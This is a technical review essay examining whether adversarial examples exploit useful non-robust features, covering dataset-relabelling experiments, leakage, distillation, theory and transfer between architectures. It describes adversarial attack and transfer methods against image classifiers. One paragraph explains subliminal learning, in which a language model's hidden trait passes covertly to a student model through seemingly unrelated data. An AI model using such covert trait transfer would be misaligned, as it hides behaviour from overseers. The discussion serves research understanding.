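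This study extends the finding to quite different kinds of image, but it's weaker than the original. It has no D_det version, so the small contribution from robust features is harder to rule out. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels. The first and second networks always had the same architecture, so the results provide little evidence about whether different architectures learn the same non-robust features.

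### When non-robust features mislead

A useful feature only has to match the label on average, so it can still point to the wrong class in particular pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases among unaltered photographs in *Natural Jammers* (October 2026). They ran a standard ResNet-50 and a slightly less accurate robust one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

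| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features cause the standard network to misclassify the 2,140 images (4.28%) that only the robust network got right. They call such features natural jammers.

To test this, they blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had got right, so the blur did not make images easier to classify in general.

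I would not put too much weight on the 31.8%, though.

The standard network's accuracy on these images is 0% by construction, so changing the images cannot lower it. Two classifiers also disagree on some images however they are trained, so a second standard ResNet-50 would correct some of the first one's mistakes. Some of the 2,140 errors may therefore have nothing to do with non-robust features.

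Another experiment moved the fine detail from these images onto images that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the hybrid the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When the researchers instead took one of the 2,140 images apart and put it back together, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. So the effect of the fine detail depends on the rest of the picture.

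The misleading images also differ between networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. Between architectures, the overlap was usually below 0.15. Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so the networks share some of these failures, but most are specific to one architecture. Even cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 others.

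These results are compatible with non-robust features being useful overall, since the standard network correctly classified 5,002 images that the robust one got wrong, while the reverse was true of only 2,140. But they are evidence against the idea that every network learns the same non-robust features and uses them in the same way.

### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, then standard training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a dataset called D_R.

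To build D_R, they paired each training image x with a second training image chosen at random. They adjusted the second image over 1,000 steps until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to x, then stored the result with x's label. Because the second image was chosen regardless of x's label, any feature that the robust network doesn't use should be uninformative about the label, assuming the adjustments leave those features alone. D_NR was built the same way with a standard network. To a person, images in D_R look like x, while those in D_NR look more like the random starting image.

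They then trained new networks on both sets without any defence, and attacked them under ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, D_NR | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, D_R | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

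The D_R network was never trained on adversarial examples, yet it kept 21.85% accuracy under attacks that reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero. This supports the hypothesis, but adversarial training still gives much higher robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues found that part of the gap arises because the D_R network is trained on rebuilt images but tested on ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, a D_R network had a robust accuracy of 62.49% on new images rebuilt in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

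Later researchers questioned whether the robustness was real. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four convolutional networks on the public version of D_R and attacked them with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. With an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, the networks kept between 27% and 64% accuracy under PGD, but between 0.2% and 7% under AutoAttack.

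They traced the difference to the gradients. Their networks had become extremely confident about the images they classified correctly, so the loss on those images was almost flat. PGD relies on the slope of the loss, so it stalled. The networks were hard to attack with PGD but not robust. For a small network trained on another version of D_R, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 52.18% under one gradient-based attack and 0.01% under the gradient-free attack.

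The result depended on data augmentation, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, noted that the 2022 experiments had used none. They trained a ResNet-18 on D_R and ran AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 8.24% without augmentation and 20.76% with random flips, crops and colour changes, close to the original 21.85%.

The modest robustness that Ilyas and colleagues reported seems real, at least for some architectures and with augmentation. Li and colleagues still doubted the larger claim, partly because of tests with other training paradigms. They argued that the data may not be the only source of vulnerability, and that real robustness may also require changes to training.

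The 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues found a much wider gap. Under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, their D_R network kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The 2.0% isn't directly comparable to the original 21.85%, because an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes more than three times as long as the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With a budget of 3/255, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.65, the D_R network kept 42.2% and the adversarially trained one 83.2%. Training on D_R seems to protect against small changes but hardly at all against larger ones.

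At 8/255, most of the successful attacks appeared to exploit non-robust features, which D_R was supposed to have removed. Crawford and colleagues had expected that the gap might instead be explained by adversarial bugs, which D_R could leave in place while removing the non-robust features. But their test for bugs, which checks whether an attack also affects copies of the model, flagged fewer than 10% of the successful adversarial examples, even at its loosest threshold.

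They then used the D_R network to build another dataset the same way D_R was built. The new images looked more like those in D_NR, whereas they should have looked like their labels if the network had learned only robust features. The researchers concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged during training. They think a robust feature can be made up of many useful non-robust ones, so a network trained on D_R in the standard way can learn some of those non-robust features without learning the robust one.

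This fits both the robustness at small budgets and its collapse at larger ones, although judging the new images by eye is fairly weak evidence. It also supports Nakkiran's point that the importance of non-robust features depends on what networks tend to learn as well as on the data, since this network seems to have rebuilt them from images meant to contain only robust ones.

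## Could the relabelled images teach something other than non-robust features?

A network trained only on D_rand or D_det, the two sets of adversarial images labelled with the attack's intended class, can classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the attacks had put useful non-robust features into the images. Two of the comments Distill published in August 2019 offered other explanations. One was that the attacks also strengthen robust features slightly, and the other was that the new network copies the network under attack.

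### Leakage of robust features

An attacker changes whatever lowers the loss for the intended class, which can include robust features. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust because a cat still has a value of at least 0.9 after the attack.

To build a two-class D_rand, we toss a coin to label each picture "cat" or "dog", and the attacker moves the feature by 0.1 toward the new label. Among the pictures labelled "cat", the real cats have a value of 1.1 and the dogs −0.9, so the average is +0.1. The average among the pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. This difference is small but has the right sign, so a classifier that can use only this feature will learn that higher values mean "cat" and will label every ordinary cat and dog correctly. A small leak in the training set can therefore produce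 high accuracy on the test set without any non-robust features.

In D_det, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat". The attack lowers the feature's value on cat pictures only from 1 to 0.9, so the pictures labelled "dog" average +0.9. The classifier therefore learns to associate positive values with "dog" and gets every unmodified picture wrong. A stronger attack within the budget can't prevent this, because the feature is robust.

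Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a robust linear model and used its ten outputs, one for each class, as features. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a change of ℓ2 length ε can move it by at most ε times the length of its weight vector. This allows a proof of robustness without running any attack. Goh chose features that met two conditions for every change of length up to 0.25:

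- The feature still did not point away from the correct label on average, for at least one class.
- The model it came from kept the same prediction on at least 80% of the test images.

Goh then trained a linear classifier that could use only these ten features. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on D_rand and 6.81% after training on D_det, compared with 10% for guessing.

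So robust features do leak into D_rand. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on D_rand scored 63.3%, or 53.3 percentage points above chance. Goh's ten features were enough for 13.5 points above chance, about a quarter of that. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but this appears to be the score for Restricted ImageNet.)

The real share could be larger. A deep robust network can respond to shapes and textures that no weighted sum of pixels captures, and an attack might leak those as well. Goh therefore calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound. However, Goh proved robustness only for changes of up to 0.25, while Ilyas and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 sets with a budget of 0.5. Some of the ten features may not be robust at the larger budget, in which case part of the leak would count as non-robust.

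The D_det result is much harder to explain by leakage. A linear test could miss robust features in D_det too, but any it missed would mostly point to the old class and lower the accuracy further. Goh found it plausible that non-robust features accounted for most of the accuracy on D_det. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said the risk of leakage was one reason they made D_det. In their view, D_rand still shows that standard attacks change features of the data and that networks can learn from labels that look wrong to people. D_rand can't show how much of the learning came from non-robust features.

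Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated both versions on three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their random labels never included the picture's own class, which makes leakage harder. No real cat is labelled "cat", so robust cat features are slightly rarer among images with that label than among the others, and a leak has to outweigh this difference before it can help.

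| Dataset | Attack and budget | Accuracy, random wrong class | Accuracy, next class in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2, 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 89.1% | 10.3% |

The 42.8% is close to the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for D_det with a different network. But on MNIST, under the ℓ∞ attack, accuracy falls from 89.1% with random labels to about chance with the fixed rule. Leakage could explain part of that gap, or the new network may have preferred the visible digits. Either way, a high score with random labels doesn't guarantee that non-robust features can outweigh visible ones.

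### Learning from another network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from a wholly mislabelled training set even if the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used this network to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

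Training a new network on another network's mistakes works because the mistakes follow patterns. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes will learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

The images can come from a different task. Wallace trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it reached 99.1% accuracy, and used it to label the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST as digits. The labels are nonsense to a person (one dress is labelled "8"). A second network trained only on the clothing images and these labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images to match MNIST's brightness statistics.

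Wallace described all of this as distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. On this view, D_rand and D_det are just two more sets of inputs paired with a trained network's mistaken predictions, and a new network trained on them partly recovers the old one.

In a toy example, Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square, randomly assigned each point one of two labels, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. A new network trained only on adversarial versions of the points, with the wrong labels, classified 23 of the original 32 correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. Since the original labels were random, there was no pattern in the data to learn, so the new network could only have picked up what the old one had memorised.

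But the labels in Wallace's image experiments came from the first network, so they carried information about it. The labels in D_det and D_rand carry no information about the ResNet-50 under attack, so the new network can learn about it only from the changed pixels. Visible features such as green backgrounds could also help Wallace's second network, whereas those in D_det point to the wrong class. Robust features may therefore account for much of the 49.7%, which makes it weak evidence about which features the networks trained on D_det learned from.

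### Is distillation a rival explanation?

Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation is their own hypothesis if it means copying a network's features rather than its weights. The weights of a ResNet-50 have no counterparts in a network with a different layout, yet other architectures also learned from a D_det set built with a ResNet-50. They must have learned to respond to the same patterns in images. In World 1, a distilled network would have learned only useless quirks and failed the test.

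This reply combines an argument about architecture with one about accuracy, and research on language models has since weakened the first. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a hidden trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, and a "student" trained on the data acquires it. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared initial weights, which cause training on the teacher's outputs to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the models must share their initial weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between language models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

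A preference for an animal doesn't help a model classify anything. If the October result carries over to image classifiers, transfer between architectures doesn't prove that what transfers is a feature of the data. The argument from accuracy still holds, because a useless trait would not have helped the new networks classify ordinary images.

Whether distillation makes different predictions depends on how strongly we state it. The strong claim is that a new network can recover the old one from any large set of inputs labelled with the old one's predictions. This is testable and seems to be false. Milli and colleagues tried and failed to rebuild a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran built a set of adversarial images whose labels match the source network's predictions, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues use this set as their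 main evidence, since the strong claim can't explain why its results should differ from those of D_det.

They also offered a more theoretical argument based on VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Identifying a classifier exactly takes at least k labelled points if its family has VC dimension k, and for neural networks k is larger than the training set. This rules out exact recovery but has little bearing on approximate recovery, which is all that Wallace claimed. The network that learned digits from clothes scored 91.04% even though it had surely not recovered the original exactly.

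A weaker claim is that the new network learns whatever features the first network used and the attack changed. This predicts the same test scores as the non-robust features hypothesis, for both D_det and Nakkiran's set. The two claims have different implications for transfer, though, because transfer depends on what networks learn from ordinary images. A network trained on D_det could learn a feature from the first network that it would never have learned from ordinary images.

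### What the theory proves

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki published two theoretical papers in 2024 on why training on relabelled adversarial images works. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* they consider two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer that trains for an unlimited time. They also assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply the matching pixel values of any two images and add up the products, the total is close to zero. Under these conditions, the network classifies a picture z by the sign of

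S(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ its label, λₙ a positive weight, and ⟨xₙ, z⟩ the sum of products just described, which measures how much z resembles xₙ. The network in effect compares z with every training image and takes a weighted vote.

To push a picture toward class t, an attacker follows the gradient of this vote, which is q = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ. The perturbation is ε · t · q/‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the length of q. So every perturbation is a faint blend of the whole training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. It contains information about every training image, even though it looks like noise to a person.

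A second network, trained on the altered images with their new labels tₙ, then classifies z by the sign of

(weighted average of tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε · S(z)/‖q‖.

The average comes from the mislabelled pictures, and the other term comes from the perturbations. The perturbation term always has the same sign as the first network's output, so the two networks agree whenever that term is larger in magnitude than the average.

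With random labels, the effects of the mislabelled pictures mostly cancel out. For a typical z that weakly resembles all N training images, the pictures' combined effect is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the perturbation term is of order d/√N, so the perturbation term dominates when N is large enough. This can fail for pictures that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest, because the wrong labels of those few can determine the result.

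The mislabelled images' contributions don't cancel if the attacker flips every label, as in a two-class D_det. Suppose all the images have length R and equal weights. Leaving out the common weight, the mislabelled images then contribute −1/N times the vote, and the perturbations contribute ε/(R√N) times the vote. The second network agrees with the first only if ε is greater than R/√N. But the theorem applies only if the altered images remain nearly orthogonal, which for large N requires ε to be below about 0.58 · R/√N, so in this simple case the second network would learn the wrong labels.

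To handle flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues also assume that each image is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part, and that standard networks use only the non-robust part. The second network can then succeed. But the flipped-label experiment is the version that best rules out leakage, and the theory's account of it assumes non-robust features from the start.

For random labels, the proof doesn't need features of the data at all, as one of their experiments shows. They generated 1,000 images of pure noise with 10,000 values each, labelled them at random, and trained a network that memorised the labels. They then perturbed 10,000 new noise images to make the network assign them randomly chosen classes, and trained a second network on the results. Its predictions matched the random labels of 99% of the original 1,000 images. Without the perturbations, accuracy was 50%.

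No pattern could predict the label of a new noise image, so this dataset has no useful features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. The perturbations contained information about what the first network had memorised, much as in Wallace's example with 32 points. The theorem shows that the second network imitates the first, so the second will be accurate on new images if the first is, but it doesn't explain why the first is accurate. This result is closer to Wallace's reading than to a proof of the non-robust features hypothesis, although Kumano and colleagues present it as support for the hypothesis.

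On real datasets, networks learned much less from perturbations added to noise. They scored between 27.9% and 33.2% on MNIST, depending on the attack, and about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the assumption about orthogonal images and proves a result for any data and any perturbation budget. The earlier theorem allowed only budgets that shrink as the training set grows, unlike those used in real attacks. The new result doesn't have this limit, but it requires a very wide network, in which the number of hidden units grows at least with the square of d. The weights of such a network barely move from their random starting values, so its behaviour is almost linear and much easier to analyse. In experiments on artificial data, about 100 hidden units were enough.

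The two networks start from independent random weights, so their agreement doesn't depend on a shared starting point. The proof replaces each network with a simple formula and shows that the networks agree on z if both formulas give values far enough from zero and the two values have the same sign. The same-sign condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kumano and colleagues show that it holds if z consistently resembles the images of one class and the negatives of the other, so the structure of the data matters here. More pixel values always make the conditions easier to meet, while more images, longer training or a larger budget help only up to a point.

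Both papers cover only shallow networks, in which the perturbations are blends of raw training images. Deep networks probably rely on more abstract features, and neither proof covers how an attack changes them.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) comes closer to deriving what Kumano and colleagues had to assume for flipped labels. It proves that standard training on structured data with both robust and non-robust features mainly learns the non-robust ones. The resulting adversarial perturbations point against those features. The proof supports the claim that standard networks favour non-robust features when the data contain both kinds, but it assumes that the data contain them.

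## Do models that learn the same non-robust features fall for the same attacks?

The experiments with relabelled images show that networks can learn from the features an attack changes, but not that those features make attacks transfer. If the features do make attacks transfer, the architectures that learn the most from one model's perturbations should also be fooled most often by that model's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction in 2019.

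### Five architectures and one source

They used the CIFAR-10 version of D_det, built by attacking a standard ResNet-50. For five convolutional architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) they measured two quantities:

- **Learnability:** the accuracy on ordinary test images of a network trained only on D_det.
- **Transfer:** how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fool a standard network of the same architecture.

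The two measurements come from different networks that share only their architecture. The network under attack was not trained on D_det, so its vulnerability can't come from that dataset.

The architectures that learned more from D_det were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks. On the graph, test accuracy after training on D_det ranges from roughly 25% to 50%, and the attacks' transfer success rate ranges from roughly 60% to 100%. VGG-16 is lowest on both measures and ResNet-50 is highest.

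At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test with targeted attacks, counting an attack as successful only when the target model predicted the intended class. Transfer rates were lower, with none much above 80%, but the relationship held. They also cite Nakkiran's non-transferable examples, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

### Why the two quantities should go together

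In the two-feature example, only feature 1 is robust. Suppose architecture A gives feature 2 the best weight, B gives it a quarter of that weight, and C can't compute it.

As before, an attacker fools A's model by moving feature 2 by 0.2 against the label, which swaps the feature's class averages of +0.1 and −0.1. The attacker then tries the altered pictures on the models of B and C. This time the attacker also swaps the labels of the altered pictures and trains a new model of each architecture on them. The new models use feature 1 backwards, with a negative weight.

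| Architecture | Weights after ordinary training | Error under the attack | Weights after relabelled training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 40) | 91.0% | (−1, 40) | 91.0% |
| B | (1, 10) | 50.0% | (−1, 10) | 50.0% |
| C | (1, 0) | 15.9% | (−1, 0) | 15.9% |

The error under attack equals the accuracy after relabelled training in every row. If w is the weight on feature 2, then for a picture labelled +1, the ordinary model's average score under attack is 1 − 0.1w, and the relabelled model's average score on the unaltered picture is −1 + 0.1w. These averages are opposites and the scores have the same spread, so the ordinary model is wrong under attack exactly as often as the relabelled model is right on unaltered pictures.

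The exact match depends on the size of the attack. With a shift of 0.3, the errors would be 99.9%, 81.4% and 15.9%, and the accuracies 95.5%, 76.0% and 15.9%. The order of the architectures stays the same, and we should expect only the order to match in real networks.

The hardest test of the hypothesis would be a case like a fourth architecture, D. Suppose D ignores feature 2 but relies just as heavily on another non-robust feature with the same statistics, which A doesn't use. D is as easy to attack directly as A. But because the two share no non-robust features, the attack on A leaves D's error at 1.3%, and a D model trained on the relabelled pictures gets only 1.3% of ordinary pictures right.

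### How much the correlation proves

The graph has only five points, and one of them compares ResNet-50 with itself. The other four architectures are also convolutional networks, which tend to resemble one another, so the set may contain nothing like D. Without such a case, it's hard to tell whether the graph reflects overlap with ResNet-50's features or something more general. Some architectures may be better at picking up faint patterns. They would learn more from D_det and also rely on more non-robust features after ordinary training, which would make them easier to fool with examples from any source.

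VGG-16 is an important case because it lags far behind the other architectures on the graph. Nakano (2019), who pointed out this gap in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, noted that the graph shows how well each architecture captures the features that *ResNet-50* uses. Nakano also suggested that VGG might be worse at capturing non-robust features in general. If so, VGG should be clearly more robust than ResNet, but Nakano found only a few papers reporting that it is slightly more robust. So VGG probably has plenty of non-robust features of its own, and its position on the graph fits well with the idea that different architectures' non-robust features partly overlap.

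A later experiment complicates this. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that one ResNet-18 assigned each image a random class and a second ResNet-18 assigned it a different random class. They then trained new networks on the altered images, labelled with one of the two classes.

| Labels | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
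| --- | --- | --- |
| Class intended for one ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Class intended for the other ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Waseda and colleagues found that VGG-16 learned from the ResNets' perturbations about as well as another ResNet did. The hypothesis therefore predicts that attacks on the ResNets would transfer about equally well to both, but they found that attacks transferred better within an architecture family than between families.

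The comparison is rough, though. The VGG-16 that learned from the relabelled images used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and makes training easier. The one in the transfer tests apparently didn't. The perturbations could also be twice as large as in D_det, and because the labels were random, the network could also have learned from some robust features. Still, the comparison suggests that VGG's low score on D_det may be partly due to how the network was trained.

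Changing the source model would be a better test. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measured transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models and found that adversarial examples sometimes transfer much better in one direction than the other. Those built on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those built on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. The hypothesis therefore predicts that Inception-v2 would learn a lot from a D_det built on VGG-16, and that VGG-16 would learn little from one built on Inception-v2. If the correlation instead arose because some architectures are easier to train in general, the same architectures would learn best whichever model supplied the perturbations.

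Later comparisons cover more models but measure other things. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested transfer with 36 adversarially trained models, including vision transformers, but its benchmark doesn't measure how well each architecture learns from another's perturbations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that attacks on similar architectures produce similar perturbations. Similar perturbations would help attacks transfer between those networks whether or not they contain useful features.

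*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* comes closer to answering this question by comparing the input regions to which models are sensitive. Robust classifiers had similar sensitive regions even across architectures, and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as the strongest of the attacks designed for transfer. This supports the idea that similar models share vulnerabilities, and suggests that designing an attack for transfer adds little when the models are already similar. But sensitive regions are not features, and the study doesn't test whether the changes in those regions help to predict labels.

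The overlap that matters for transfer may depend on the attack as well as on the pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that detect faked images. Under one attack, transfer depended more on whether the surrogate and target shared a backbone (the main network inside the detector), while under another it depended more on shared pretraining and training data. The study proposes that shared data may lead different architectures to learn overlapping non-robust cues, though it did not measure the models' internal representations. If different attacks exploit different parts of the overlap, a single learnability score can't predict transfer for all of them.

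### Do the models make the same mistake?

The hypothesis also predicts which mistake a target model will make. If an attack adds features of dogs to a picture of a cat, a model that uses those features in the same way should classify the picture as a dog rather than as some other wrong class.

Waseda and colleagues sorted the outcomes by whether the target model still answered correctly, chose the same wrong class as the surrogate, or chose a different wrong class. They counted only pictures that both models classified correctly before the attack and that the surrogate misclassified afterwards. They tested one-step attacks and ten-step PGD on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes).

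Most mistakes were the same. Across pairs of models, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the rate of all mistakes, but a high correlation is expected because same mistakes make up most of the total.

Their counts for one pair of models are easier to interpret. They ran targeted PGD on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, then repeated the attack against ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

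| Outcome | Attack on ResNet-18 | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images that fooled ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| VGG-16 correct | 3,910 (85.3%) | 1,954 (64.9%) |
| VGG-16 made the same mistake | 426 (9.3%) | 842 (28.0%) |
| VGG-16 made a different mistake | 250 (5.5%) | 216 (7.2%) |

Under the attack on ResNet-18 alone, VGG-16 made 676 mistakes, and 63% of them were the same as ResNet-18's. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 11% would have matched. The attacker chose the target classes at random, so the agreement can't just come from both models confusing similar classes, such as cats and dogs. This is good evidence that the two networks respond to some of the same features. But the attack failed on VGG-16 in 85% of cases, so VGG-16 also doesn't respond to much of what is in the perturbations.

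Untargeted attacks are harder to interpret because they tend to push a picture into the nearest wrong class, which may be the same for two models for reasons other than shared non-robust features. Waseda and colleagues also tested a dataset of 100 aircraft types, where random mistakes would match 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks often caused models to make the same mistake. Targeted attacks did so far less often, though still more than 1% of the time. Similarity between classes may explain part of that difference.

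### Different mistakes

Even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, one-step targeted attacks caused two networks with the same architecture and initial weights to make different mistakes about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations led to more shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues explain this by supposing that one perturbation can contain features of several classes, which models weigh differently. For example, an attack on a cat picture might add 3 units of evidence for "dog" and 2 for "frog". A model that weighs them equally classifies the picture as a dog, while one that gives frog features double weight classifies it as a frog, by 4 units to 3.

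To show that this can happen, they built adversarial examples with two intended classes, one for each of two models. The attack minimises the sum of the two models' losses, with each loss calculated for that model's intended class. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10 it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then trained new networks on the altered images, labelled with the intended classes for one model or the other.

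New networks mostly learned from both sets of labels. When the attack targeted ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on STL-10, a new ResNet-18 reached 24.0% accuracy when trained on the classes intended for ResNet-18 and 53.7% when trained on those intended for VGG-16. Guessing would give 10%. So the same small perturbation can contain useful features of two classes at once.

One result was a failure, although Waseda and colleagues count it as a success because it is above chance (10%). On CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 trained on VGG-16's intended classes scored only 10.2%, while a new VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels scored 71.0%. Perhaps VGG-16 uses features that ResNet-18 can't learn, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. But ResNet-18 did not fail in this way on STL-10, so its training on CIFAR-10 may just have gone wrong.

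The experiment shows that an attacker can deliberately put two classes of features into one image, but not that different mistakes normally arise this way. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes, whether the same across models or different, may have other causes.

This account also risks explaining too much, because it fits every possible outcome. We can say that a target model uses the features similarly if it makes the same mistake, differently if it makes a different mistake, and not much if it answers correctly. The account becomes testable only if we can measure which features a model uses before we see its mistakes.

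Waseda and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 at once to test whether different mistakes come from features that only some models use. If they do, an attack restricted to features that both models share should cause fewer different mistakes. The number fell from 250 to 216, which they take as confirmation. But the attack on both models also fooled ResNet-18 much less often, and different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of the attacks that did fool it. Different mistakes fell from 37% to 20% of VGG-16's mistakes, but mainly because same mistakes became much more common. The result supports their explanation of same mistakes much better than their explanation of different ones.

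A stricter test would start with different mistakes that nobody designed. Researchers could collect many pictures that cause such mistakes, label each with the wrong class that the target model chose, and train a new network on them. If the network learned nothing about those classes, that would count strongly against the explanation. If it did learn, the result would be harder to interpret, because Wallace showed that networks can learn from another network's mistakes even on unaltered images. The researchers would need to compare it with the result of training on the same pictures without the perturbations.

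### Training models to use different features

All the evidence so far compares models without changing which features they use. Changing those features and testing whether transfer changes too would be more convincing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did something close to this with *DVERGE*, a method for training an ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged) so that its members have different vulnerabilities.

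The members first train on ordinary images. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image x and an unrelated image s with its correct label.
2. For each member, change s within a perturbation budget until a hidden layer of that member responds to it as it would to x. The altered picture still looks like s to a person, but contains the non-robust features by which that member recognises x.
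3. Train every *other* member to give the altered picture the label of s.

In symbols, member i minimises

Σ_{j≠i} L( fᵢ(s′ⱼ), yₛ ),

where s′ⱼ is the picture altered for member j, yₛ is the correct label of s, and L is the loss. Each member learns to ignore the non-robust features that the others use. Unlike in adversarial training, it doesn't train against attacks on itself, so it can keep non-robust features of its own.

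Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with 50-step PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another.

Two earlier methods for making ensembles diverse did much worse. With ADP, which makes members disagree about the less likely classes, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred. GAL pushes the members' gradients in different directions, but more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of its three networks. Training on the members' non-robust features separated their vulnerabilities, but making their gradients differ was not enough to do so.

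Almost any theory of transfer would predict some of this success. Step 2 is a kind of targeted attack, as Yang and colleagues point out, so step 3 amounts to training each member on adversarial examples made for the others. It is more informative that the ensemble's ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of a standard ensemble, while its resistance to direct attacks remained low. If the training had simply removed the members' non-robust features, we would expect robust networks with noticeably lower ordinary accuracy. The natural reading is that the members still relied on useful non-robust features, but on different ones.

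Combining DVERGE with adversarial training had similar results. The combination was more accurate on ordinary images and more robust to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less robust to large direct attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to limited capacity, since a network that learns more robust features has less room for diverse non-robust ones.

They didn't check directly that each member's features were useful. One way to check would be to build a separate D_det from each member and train a new network on each. If the members use different useful features, every new network should learn to classify ordinary images, even though attacks on one member hardly affect the others.

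If that reading is right, CIFAR-10 contains enough non-robust features for three networks of the same architecture to classify well while sharing very few of them. Any two models would then be likely to learn similar non-robust features because of ordinary training, although the data make their shared vulnerabilities possible.

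## Why do some adversarial examples fool only one model?

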